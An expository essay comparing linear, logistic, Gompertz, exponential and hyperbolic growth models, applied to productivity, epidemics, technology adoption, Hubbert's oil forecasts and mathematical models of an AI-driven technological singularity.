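Philippon found that total factor productivity (A) grows linearly, not exponentially as economists normally assume. With US productivity set to 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 every year. The growth rate was therefore 2.45% at the start and half that once productivity had doubled, about 40 years later. Economists have long puzzled over why US productivity growth slowed after the 1970s. If growth is linear, a slowdown is expected, because a constant yearly increase becomes a smaller percentage as productivity rises.

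Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to productivity from 1947 to 1983, and both fitted about equally well. When he extended them to 2019, actual productivity stayed close to the straight line but fell far below the exponential. He also made rolling forecasts ten years ahead for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The linear model did better in every country, and across the various tests the exponential model's typical errors were about 30% to 60% larger. Even in Taiwan, where productivity rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, it followed a nearly straight line.

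Even if productivity grows linearly, living standards can rise by larger amounts each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital. In Philippon's model, output per hour is proportional in the long run to A^(1/(1 − α)), where A is productivity. With α at 0.3, output per hour grows roughly as time to the power 1.43, though its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

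Philippon explains the linear pattern by weak feedback between discoveries. A better microscope may help researchers find new drugs, but that gives only one round of benefit unless the drugs help someone build a better microscope. He also asks what would have happened if the US productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Productivity today would be 58% higher in the exponential model, with output per hour about twice as high, but only 10% higher in the linear model. He finds the exponential result wildly implausible, and many readers will agree, though this argument relies on intuition rather than data.

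The most serious difficulty is that a single straight line does not fit the long run. Philippon's US series changes slope around 1930, and his British series changes slope between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830. He links these changes to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and suggests that a new one has a small, fixed chance of appearing each year. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the linear pattern for recent decades but objects that the model does not determine how often the slope changes or by how much. Growth over many centuries has been faster than linear, so the changes would have to become larger and more frequent, and a fixed yearly chance would not make them do so.

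A linear model could also beat an exponential one in a statistical test because of the size of the yearly shocks rather than the shape of the trend. US productivity growth rates varied about three times as much before the Second World War as after it, while absolute yearly changes varied by similar amounts in both periods. A linear model with shocks of constant size matches this pattern automatically.

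Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reply to both points with a more formal test. They started with a 10% weight on the linear model and 90% on the exponential model, then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted US productivity ten years ahead. The linear model's weight stayed around 10% until the 1970s and was close to 100% after 1980, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The result held when they let the size of the shocks change up to three times, and when they allowed the exponential model two breaks in its growth rate but the linear model only one break in its slope. The linear model did better on forecast errors in 22 of the 23 countries. The result was unclear for China, whose growth took off around 1980.

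So the linear model's success does not come from milder shocks or from allowing many breaks. But the reply does not explain the breaks, and it tests only two curve shapes. Jones and colleagues say they could not reject a curve that bends upward less than the exponential, and in a later version of the paper they describe US growth as "conditionally additive". Constant increments are also far from universal. Measured against the US level of 1947, yearly productivity gains fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan.

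Whether productivity growth is linear also depends on how economists write the equation. If they attach productivity to labour alone, the same data give a new series equal to A^(1/(1 − α)). This conversion keeps exponential growth exponential but bends a straight line into a curve, so the two series can't both be exactly linear. Philippon found that the labour version was close to linear when he excluded improvements in education from productivity, and that the original version was close to linear when he included them. He had no clear statistical reason to prefer one over the other. There is therefore strong evidence that US productivity growth has been slower than exponential since the war, but weaker evidence that r is exactly 0.

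### Epidemics that spread through neighbours

Epidemiologists can count cases and know roughly how one leads to another, whereas economists have to infer productivity from other figures. In standard models each infected person infects a fixed number of others, so an outbreak grows exponentially until people who can still catch the disease become scarce. Cécile Viboud, Lone Simonsen and Gerardo Chowell tested this in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks* (2016) by fitting the feedback equation to the early part of 20 outbreaks, with A as the cumulative number of cases and the exponent r allowed to vary. The exponent was above 0.9 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, which is nearly exponential, and 0.14 for Ebola in Bomi, a county in Liberia. It averaged 0.59 across the districts worst hit by the West African Ebola epidemic.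 Growth well below exponential was especially common for diseases that do not spread through the air.

The pattern of contacts explains how this can happen while almost everyone is still uninfected. A crop disease that spreads only between neighbouring plants in a large field forms a growing disc of infected plants. Only the plants at the edge can pass the disease on, because those in the middle have no healthy neighbours left. When the number of infected plants rises 100-fold, the edge gets only ten times longer, because a circle's circumference varies as the square root of its area. So r is 1/2, and the total grows as the square of time. In a single row of plants, the infected stretch never has more than two ends, so r is 0 and growth is linear.

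People who catch Ebola mostly infect relatives and carers, whose contacts overlap heavily, so its spread resembles the field. An airborne virus in a city reaches strangers, and every traveller can start a new cluster, which pushes the exponent r towards 1. But people also lower r when they hear of an outbreak and respond by washing their hands, staying at home and isolating the sick. A health ministry can't tell from a fitted value of 0.59 how much of the slowing comes from overlapping contacts and how much from caution.

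Allowing for growth slower than exponential can improve a forecast. An outbreak with 100 cases that is now growing by 10% a day will reach about 2,000 cases in 30 days if growth is exponential, but about 700 if the number of new cases per day is proportional to total cases raised to the power 0.59.

### Extending the same 30 years in two ways

Productivity grows much more slowly than an epidemic, so forecasts from the wrong curve take longer to develop large errors. If productivity starts at 1 and rises by exactly 0.0245 a year for 30 years, a pattern like the one Philippon describes for the United States, an exponential fitted to it will grow at 1.8% a year and stay within 3% of the data throughout. Real productivity data are noisy enough to hide an error of that size.

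| Years after the record ends | Linear forecast | Exponential forecast | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.13 | 7% |
| 30 | 2.47 | 3.06 | 24% |
| 50 | 2.96 | 4.41 | 49% |
| 100 | 4.19 | 10.9 | 162% |

The choice between an exponential and a linear model hardly matters for a ten-year plan, but it matters a great deal for a pension system or a climate policy. Philippon compares the two models' forecasts of US output in 2060, with population held constant. The exponential model forecasts twice the 2020 level, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6 times. The linear model forecasts 1.59 times the 2020 level, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76.

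Both forecasts assume that whatever drove the trend will continue, and in research the driver has been a rapidly growing workforce. That growth can hide falling returns. Chip density grew at a steady exponential rate for over 40 years, but the research behind each doubling grew 18-fold, which the density figures didn't show.

The 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s also complicates the linear result. Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to 0 for the economy as a whole, because productivity rises by constant amounts. But for the yearly gains to stay the same while research effort grew so much, either the extra researchers added almost nothing, so that λ is near 0, or φ is far below 0 and each discovery has made the next one much harder. Jones and colleagues accept that linear growth does not solve this puzzle.

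The two explanations lead to very different forecasts if research effort stops growing. Starting from productivity growth of 1.45% a year, an exponential doubles in 48 years. If λ is near 0 and φ is 0, the end of growth in research effort has almost no effect, and productivity continues in a straight line and doubles in 69 years. If λ is 1 and φ is −2.5, doubling takes about 200 years. A forecaster who has only the productivity series can't tell the last two cases apart, because both produce the same straight line while research effort keeps growing.

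## The case for a ceiling, and for decline after the peak

Linear productivity growth has no ceiling, but the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* treats levelling off at a limit as the usual pattern, both for what technologies can do and for how many people buy them. It counts Moore's law as an important exception. Some technologies also peak and then decline, and the mathematics of the ceiling explains one common way this happens.

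### How the logistic curve approaches its ceiling

Verhulst was responding to the economist Thomas Malthus, who had argued that a population multiplies until it outgrows its resources. In his logistic equation, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K). To turn this into a curve, compare the size already reached, A, with the gap that remains, K − A. The size grows at the rate k(K − A)/K. The gap loses each year exactly what the size gains, so it shrinks at the rate kA/K. The ratio A/(K − A) therefore grows at the sum of the two rates:

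k(K − A)/K + kA/K = k

This sum is constant, so the ratio grows exponentially even though A does not. The logistic plot is therefore a straight line, and solving for A gives the S-curve.

Suppose the ceiling is 100, the quantity starts at 1, and k is 0.3 a year. The ratio starts at 1/99. When the quantity reaches 10% of the ceiling, the ratio is 10/90. The ratio has then grown 11-fold, which takes ln(11)/0.3 = 8.0 years. It has grown 99-fold when the quantity reaches the inflection point, after 15.3 years, and 891-fold when the quantity reaches 90% of the ceiling, after 22.6 years.

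| Year | Size | Growth rate | Increase per year | Gap left | Exponential with the same k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29.7% | 0.3 | 99 | 1 |
| 8.0 | 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 90 | 11 |
| 15.3 | 50 | 15% | 7.5 | 50 | 99 |
| 22.6 | 90 | 3% | 2.7 | 10 | 891 |
| 30 | 98.8 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8,100 |

A forecast of exponential growth would be only 10% too high after eight years. It would be twice the true size at the inflection point and ten times the true size 7.3 years later.

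After the inflection point, the gap to the ceiling is easier to follow than the size. The gap shrinks by 15% a year at the inflection point and by 27% a year once the quantity reaches 90% of the ceiling. From then on the rate stays close to 30%, so the gap decays almost exponentially. The end of the curve is a mirror image of the beginning, with the gap halving about every 2.3 years, the same time the quantity took to double at first.

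### The Gompertz curve

The logistic curve makes the growth rate depend on size. The Gompertz curve, named after a British actuary who studied death rates in the 1820s, makes it depend on time. The growth rate itself decays exponentially:

g = g₀e^(−δt)

Here δ is the rate at which growth fades. Adding up the growth rate over all future time gives g₀/δ, so the quantity levels off at e^(g₀/δ) times its starting size. If a 30% growth rate fades by 5% a year, the exponent is 0.3/0.05 = 6 and the quantity grows about 400-fold. If it fades by 2.5% a year, the exponent is 12 and the quantity grows about 160,000-fold.

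Halving the rate at which growth fades squares the total growth factor, but the difference takes a long time to appear. After ten years, the quantity with the original fading rate has grown 10.6-fold and the one with the halved rate 14.2-fold.

The two curves also have different inflection points, at half the ceiling for a logistic curve and at 1/e of the ceiling, or about 37%, for a Gompertz curve. If the yearly increase in some quantity peaks when the quantity is at 50, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100 and a Gompertz curve implies one of about 136. To choose between them, a forecaster can plot the percentage growth rate against size and then against the logarithm of size. Logistic growth gives a falling straight line on the first plot, and Gompertz growth gives one on the second.

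### Why adoption levels off

In *An uncertain growth*, a review of Vaclav Smil's book *Growth*, Curtis (2020) notes that mobile phones spread along the same kind of curve as a sunflower gaining height over a summer. The spread of a product such as the phone eventually slows because fewer people are left who don't have it.

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric applied this idea to cases where a new product replaces an old one that does the same job, such as margarine replacing butter or detergent replacing soap. They assumed that the new product's share of the market, f, follows

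df/dt = kf(1 − f)

This is a logistic equation with a ceiling of 100%. Early on, growth is nearly exponential because each gain in share makes the product cheaper, better known and easier to find. Later it slows because few users of the old product are left to convert. Going from 10% to 90% of the market takes 4.4/k years, or 14.6 years when k is 0.3.

Because the ceiling is known, a forecaster needs only two measurements. If a product's share rises from 2% to 5% in four years, the ratio f/(1 − f) has grown at a continuously compounded rate of 24% a year, and at that pace the product will hold half the market in another 12 years. The method's weak point is its assumption that the new product will completely replace the old one. Margarine, for example, has not fully replaced butter.

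Frank Bass, who studied marketing, had published a model of first-time purchases in 1969. In his equation F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The constant p covers people who buy on their own initiative, and q covers those who imitate earlier buyers. If p is zero, the equation is logistic, but then a product with no buyers can never get its first one. If q is zero, there is no S-curve, because sales start at their highest and decay exponentially. With fairly typical values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, yearly sales start at 3% of the eventual market. They peak at 11% after about six years, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought, and then fall.

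In Bass's model, the number of owners keeps rising towards its ceiling after sales peak, so falling sales don't mean the product has failed. A manufacturer who extrapolates from early sales will build too much capacity just as the market fills up.

### Physical limits and the stall in clock speeds

Imitation and market size don't explain why a machine would stop getting faster. That happens only when engineers meet an obstacle they can't remove at a reasonable cost. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, is a good example. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and by the end of 2004 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz, nearly 60 times as fast.

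The limit came from heat. The heat a transistor gives off when it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and the clock speed. For decades, engineers could make a transistor 30% smaller in each direction, cut its capacitance and voltage by 30%, and run it about 40% faster. Each transistor then gave off about half as much heat (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed about the same.

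Around 2005 designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the factor is 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor gives off as much heat as the larger one did, and twice as many in the same area give off twice the heat. Chips were already giving off nearly as much heat as an affordable fan could remove. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only about 60% more than the Pentium 4 of 20 years earlier.

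The ceiling held for one measure of performance, but designers got around it by adding processor cores. Before forecasting a ceiling, a forecaster should therefore ask whether users care about the limited quantity itself or about something engineers can achieve another way.

### Modis's S-curve for all technological change

The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis makes a much broader claim, that technological change as a whole follows a logistic curve and has already passed its midpoint. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined 13 lists of turning points in history, from the Big Bang to the internet. The 302 dates fell into clusters, from which he took 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He treated all 28 as equally important, so he could calculate the complexity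 each one added from the length of the gap that followed, with a gap half as long meaning twice as much added complexity.

Modis fitted two curves to these values, plotting them against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The better fit was a bell-shaped curve, the rate of increase of a logistic curve, and it peaked at about 1990. He forecast that change would slow from then on, with the next three milestones coming around 2038, 2083 and 2152.

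The second curve was exponential only as a function of milestone number. Each gap is 0.47 times as long as the one before, so the next gaps last 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3.0 years and so on. These gaps add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2026. As a function of time, the curve is a hyperbola with r = 2. Modis had therefore compared a logistic curve with a finite-time singularity, and had not tested growth by a constant percentage per year.

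*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calculates a singularity date from similar data but sees it as an inflection point, after which development slows.

Later events count against the hyperbola. Modis updated the 2002 forecast some twenty years later and noted that none of the milestones the hyperbola predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve put the next milestone at about 2033, 38 years after the internet milestone of 1995.

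The logistic forecast was also wrong, because it was too slow. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than forecast. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones in human history, beginning with the use of fire, and the curve peaks between the internet and AI. Interpolating between those two dates puts the peak at about 2015, though Modis places it at the present. The estimated date of the peak therefore moved by at least 25 years in the 23 years between the two papers.

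The milestones also show no slowdown yet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the whole list is longer than the one before it. The predicted decline therefore comes entirely from the curve Modis chose. He expects the next comparable milestone around 2050, so one that arrived much sooner would be further evidence against his curve.

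The choice of milestones also depends heavily on judgement. Modis counts AI, big data and social media as a single milestone, and counting them separately would make the gaps between milestones much shorter. He accepts that people remember recent events better than old ones, which would make change appear to accelerate, but replies that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten. He adds that the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, largely determine the shape of the fitted curve. That makes forgetting less of a problem, but six points are very few for fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers.

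In the blog post *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Culpepper (2015) objects that Modis does not adequately explain what the constraint is. Modis has two answers. The first, taken from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, is that a system with too many connections becomes less adaptable. The second is that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, and that newborns need roughly that long before they can contribute. But the number of potential inventors depends on the total population, which is still rising. His argument needs complexity to follow the yearly increase instead, and he supports this mainly with an analogy to thermodynamics.

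Modis has become more cautious over time. His 2002 paper concluded that the rate of change had already peaked, while the 2026 paper leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### From a ceiling on the total to a peak in output

Modis's bell curve is an example of a general rule. When a running total follows a logistic curve, the amount added each year rises to a peak and then falls. Write P for that yearly amount, so that P = kA(1 − A/K). Its growth rate is

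k(1 − 2A/K)

This starts close to k, reaches zero when half the total has been used, and ends close to −k.

Suppose the quantity in the worked example is the total ore mined from a deposit of 100 tonnes. The increase per year in the table is then the mine's yearly output. Output starts at 0.3 tonnes a year and at first grows by almost 30% a year. It peaks at 7.5 tonnes a year after 15.3 years, when half the ore is gone, and is back to 2.7 tonnes a year after 22.6 years. By then it is falling by 24% a year, and the rate of decline approaches 30%, so the last stage is exponential decay.

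In this model, the total levels off as yearly output declines, so whether a forecaster should expect a plateau or a decline depends on which quantity matters for the question at hand. A solar panel company's revenue depends on yearly sales, while the electricity supply depends on the number of panels installed.

### Hubbert's forecast of US oil production

The best-known forecast of this kind is by the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert, who presented it to the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. His paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reported that US crude oil output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold, which no finite deposit could support for long. By the end of 1955, producers had extracted about 53 billion barrels, half of them in the previous 16 years.

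Hubbert's method needed hardly any algebra. Output of a finite resource starts at zero and must end at zero, and the area under the production curve equals the total ever extracted. Hubbert used geologists' estimates to put that total at 150 billion barrels of oil. Each grid rectangle on his graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so the whole curve could cover only six rectangles, and past production had already filled two. The remaining four had to hold the rest of the rise and all of the decline, which put the peak at about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, as much as eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

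US output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, according to Hart Energy (2018). The peak made Hubbert's reputation, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. The Carter administration later used his forecasts as a reason to refuse subsidies for domestic exploration.

Such a large addition made so little difference to the date because the time to the inflection point in the logistic formula, ln(K/A₀ − 1)/k, depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. In the worked example, doubling the ceiling from 100 to 200 doubles peak yearly output but delays the peak by only 2.3 years, about one early doubling time. While growth is fast, a forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the ceiling and still get the date of the peak roughly right.

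Hubbert also had favourable conditions. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the energy consultant Alfred Cavallo lists stable markets, fast-growing demand, cheap imports and a reasonable estimate of the oil that was easy to extract. He points out that no law of physics or chemistry makes oil production follow a logistic curve. *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, in the same journal, likewise argues that a bell curve merely describes exponential growth and decline, which are common in large populations.

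The method did worse where the estimate of reserves was poor. Hubbert assumed 1,250 billion barrels of oil for the whole world and projected that output would peak around 2000 at two and a half times its mid-1950s level. He admitted that his figure for the Middle East was very rough. In 2004 the world produced 80 million barrels a day, more than twice his projected peak.

### The revival from shale

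US petroleum production mostly fell for almost 40 years after 1970. Output of crude oil and natural gas liquids went from 11.3 million barrels a day in 1970 to 6.8 million in 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019). The decline averaged only about 1.3% a year, partly because Alaska had added a large new source. Hubbert had expected production to fall roughly as steeply as it had risen.

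Then companies learned to drill sideways through shale and other dense rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, releasing oil that would not otherwise flow. US crude oil output passed its 1970 record in 2018, averaging 10.96 million barrels a day, according to *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019), from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives 13.7 million for 2025, about 43% above the 1970 peak, and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

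Hubbert's defenders can reply that he was forecasting only the oil that producers could extract with the methods of the 1950s. Output from wells that use those methods has kept falling. In the mainland states, production from older, mostly vertical wells on land fell from 2.6 to 2.1 million barrels a day between 2010 and 2024, according to EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48* (2025). Over the same years, output from dense rock rose from 0.8 to 8.9 million barrels a day.

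In *Testing Hubbert*, Brandt (2006) finds a similar disagreement throughout the debate about oil depletion. Hubbert's followers care about when conventional oil runs down, while economists care about what people will switch to afterwards. The defence is fair to Hubbert as a geologist, but it doesn't help someone who used his curve in 2005 to forecast US oil production in 2025.

Hubbert himself warned in his paper that output might pass through "one or several maxima", and he gave Illinois as an example. Prospectors there began finding oil in about 1905 by studying the few places where rock showed at the surface, and output peaked and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 oil companies began to explore with seismographs, which could detect underground structures, and by 1940 the state had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third, from deeper rock that nobody had explored.

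The single symmetric peak became standard later. Brandt recounts that Hubbert gave no formula in 1956 and had adopted the logistic curve by 1959. The formula made the method easier to copy, but it didn't allow for cases like Illinois, where oil production had peaked twice.

The Illinois pattern recurred on a much bigger scale in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the country's largest oil region. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's Unreliability* found that Hubbert's method underestimated how much oil producers would recover there, partly because first estimates of a field's size tend to be too low. By December 2025, shale and other dense rock in the Permian supplied 44% of US crude oil, according to EIA.

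### Knowing that a ceiling exists and knowing where it is

The standard objection to ceiling forecasts is that a limit can certainly exist and still be useless for prediction. The United States can hold only so many people. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to its census counts and estimated a ceiling of 197 million. The population passed that number in the 1960s and is now above 330 million.

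Oil forecasts had the same problem. In 1962 Hubbert tried to estimate the ceiling from past production alone and got 170 billion barrels. Cavallo repeated the exercise and found that ceilings from 150 to 600 billion barrels fitted the record almost equally well. Most ceilings estimated from early data have this weakness, including those from logistic fits to AI trends. Cavallo's best fit was 150 billion barrels, with a peak in 1964, although US producers then had enough idle capacity to raise output by half. Hubbert's estimate was good because it agreed with most independent estimates of reserves.

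So the best reply to the objection is to get the ceiling from something other than the curve, and physics sometimes provides one. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the largest share of sunlight that a solar cell made of one material can turn into electricity. Current estimates put the limit for silicon at about 29%, and the best laboratory silicon cells are above 27%, so a forecaster can safely rule out a doubling of their efficiency.

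This ceiling applies only to cells that use a single material. Cells that stack a second material on top of the silicon have already passed 34%. The ceiling is also on efficiency, not cost, so module prices can keep falling after efficiency levels off, as long as manufacturers find cheaper ways to make the cells.

Market size is another independent source for the ceiling. A market share can't exceed 100%, which is why Fisher and Pry's model needs so little data. Similarly, the number of households limits first purchases of washing machines. The ceiling again depends on what the forecaster counts. The world now has more mobile subscriptions than people, although one phone per person once looked like a natural limit.

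A forecaster with only a rough ceiling can still estimate when growth will turn, as Hubbert did. Cavallo calculates that if the United States had had 350 billion barrels of easily accessible oil, about twice Hubbert's figure, the logistic model would have put the peak in 1982, only 12 years after the real one. Production at that peak would have been about 15 million barrels a day instead of 9.6 million. The delay is longer when growth is slower. Doubling the ceiling postpones the inflection point by about 12 years if early growth is 6% a year, and by about 35 years if it is 2%.

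## The case for growth faster than exponential

Growth can be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A trend nearing a ceiling instead takes longer to double each time, until it can no longer double. When the feedback exponent r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly increase, so the next doubling takes less time even though it has to add twice as much.

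The usual reason to expect growth faster than exponential is that a technology might take over the work of improving itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that this would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers have since tried to work out what curve such a process would follow.

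### Computers that speed up their own designers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave one of the first mathematical answers. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the job of making them faster. Two years later, the researchers themselves run twice as fast. The next doubling needs the same amount of their work, so it takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... years, so infinitely many fit into four years.

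Each time the speed doubles, the time left before it becomes infinite halves. At each doubling, t years from the start, the speed is therefore 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, which is a hyperbola with r = 2. Computers are 8 times as fast after three and a half years, and 1,024 times as fast about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year.

In Solomonoff's own model, people and machines work side by side. The computer science community has size c, which starts at 1, and a dollar buys an amount of computing power x. The community grows as people spend money on AI, at the rate Rx, where R is the yearly spending. Computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community, with the constant a set at 0.173 so that the original human community would double it every four years. Together these assumptions give

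dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the feedback exponent is effectively 2. If R is 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting price buys as much machine capacity as the whole human community has, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays this by only 17 years because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

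In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity might be far more than n times as productive, which would strengthen the feedback. His reasoning was that the parts of a large machine could share everything, whereas scientists can share only what they can put into words. He offered no measurements, and the machines he was writing about did not yet exist. Economists who assume that researchers duplicate each other's work expect n times as many researchers to produce less than n times as much.

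The same idea applies to Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = γS^λA^φ, where a fixed number of researchers, S, gives r = φ. If AI systems do the research, S becomes their computing power multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Ord lets A stand for that efficiency and holds computing power constant, so S rises in proportion to A and the exponent becomes r = φ + λ. With φ at 0.7 and λ at 0.5, a fixed human workforce gives r = 0.7 and slowing growth, while AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers give r = 1.2 and a singularity.

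### How far the date moves with r

The formula for the date, t* = 1/((r − 1)g₀), divides by r − 1, so a small error in r moves the date a long way when r is near 1. The table uses a starting growth rate, g₀, of 7% a year.

| r | First doubling takes | Each later doubling takes | Singularity comes after | Quantity has grown a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 years | as long as the last | never | after 197 years |
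| 1.1 | 9.6 years | 93% as long as the last | 143 years | after 107 years |
| 1.5 | 8.4 years | 71% as long as the last | 28.6 years | 10 days before the singularity |
| 2 | 7.1 years | half as long as the last | 14.3 years | 7.5 minutes before the singularity |

The first doubling is only four months shorter with r = 1.1 than with r = 1, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. A forecaster who estimates r at 1.3, give or take 0.2, would put the singularity 48 years away, with a range from 29 to 143. If the range for r includes 1, the date has no upper limit.

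The roboticist Hans Moravec encountered this sensitivity while modelling the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity". He was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as 1 + 1/n and chose units in which the initial growth rate is 1, so that the singularity comes at time n. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it still comes at a finite time for any finite n.

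### Faster than any exponential but never infinite

The feedback equation allows only powers of A, and with that restriction every super-exponential curve is a hyperbola. Ord removes the restriction by writing dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function, and asks how long the quantity takes to reach infinity. While it grows by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the times for all the gains, from the starting size A₀ upwards, gives

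t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth reaches a singularity only if this total is finite, and the total is then the date of the singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay above zero as A grows, because growth stops at any size where f(A) is zero. For f(A) = kA², the integral is 1/(kA₀), which agrees with the earlier formula for t*.

Readers can count doublings instead of using the integral. Suppose for simplicity that the growth rate changes only when a doubling is complete, and the first doubling takes one year.

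| dA/dt is proportional to | Growth rate rises in proportion to | Doublings take (years) | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing, it is constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | for ever |
| A log A | the number of the doubling | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | for ever |
| A(log A)² | the square of that number | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 ... | 1.64 years |
| A² | the size | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... | 2 years |

The second row is the surprising one. Its doubling times shrink towards zero, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, but the sum of those times has no upper limit, so it never reaches infinity. Here the growth rate is proportional to log A, which means that log A itself grows exponentially. The result is double-exponential growth:

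A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

If a quantity starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every decade, it reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty and 100 million after thirty. After a century it is still finite, at 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003. His equation gave a double exponential when it included one logarithm, but the singularity returned when he squared that logarithm. When he instead multiplied the logarithm by its own logarithm, the equation gave a triple exponential, again with no singularity.

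Ord suggests that an A log A rule could arise if doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the work done, and each researcher also gains slightly from the others' findings, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. He concedes that the range of such rules is so narrow that even slight duplication of work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could push growth out of it.

Growth rates that rise over time are another example. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold in a year and 3 trillion-fold in two years. This curve has no singularity, although many forecasters would see a hyperbola in the first three months.

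A hyperbola does not fit growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. On a hyperbola, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month. The first two rates have reciprocals of 10 months and 5 months, so a hyperbola through both would bring the reciprocal to zero, and the growth rate to infinity, in the third month.

### Earlier models of a technological singularity

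Much of the argument about singularities comes from confusion over the word. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings, including the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and the inflection point of a logistic curve. Infinite progress at a finite date is one of the nine, and he found few people, if any, who consider it plausible. The growth models he reviews differ mainly in how strongly knowledge speeds up its own growth.

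Solomonoff's model has a singularity, and so do most of Moravec's. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, V. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. If computers do all the work, V follows a hyperbola with r = 2. In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working and computers gradually overtake them:

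dV/dt = V + V²

The first term represents the contribution of people and the second that of computers, and the two are equal when V = 1. If human effort alone would double computer speed every two years, the curve is almost perfectly exponential for most of its history. Ten years before the singularity, the growth rate is only 3% higher than people would achieve alone. It is 33% higher four years before the singularity and twice as high two years before.

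Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it in stages. His model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in proportion to knowledge.

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, chose that weaker assumption, under which computers and knowledge alone produce an ordinary exponential. He then added spending on computers that grows exponentially for reasons of its own. The growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, so it also grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution he printed simplifies to the slower e^(Ct²), but the equations he started from do give a double exponential.)

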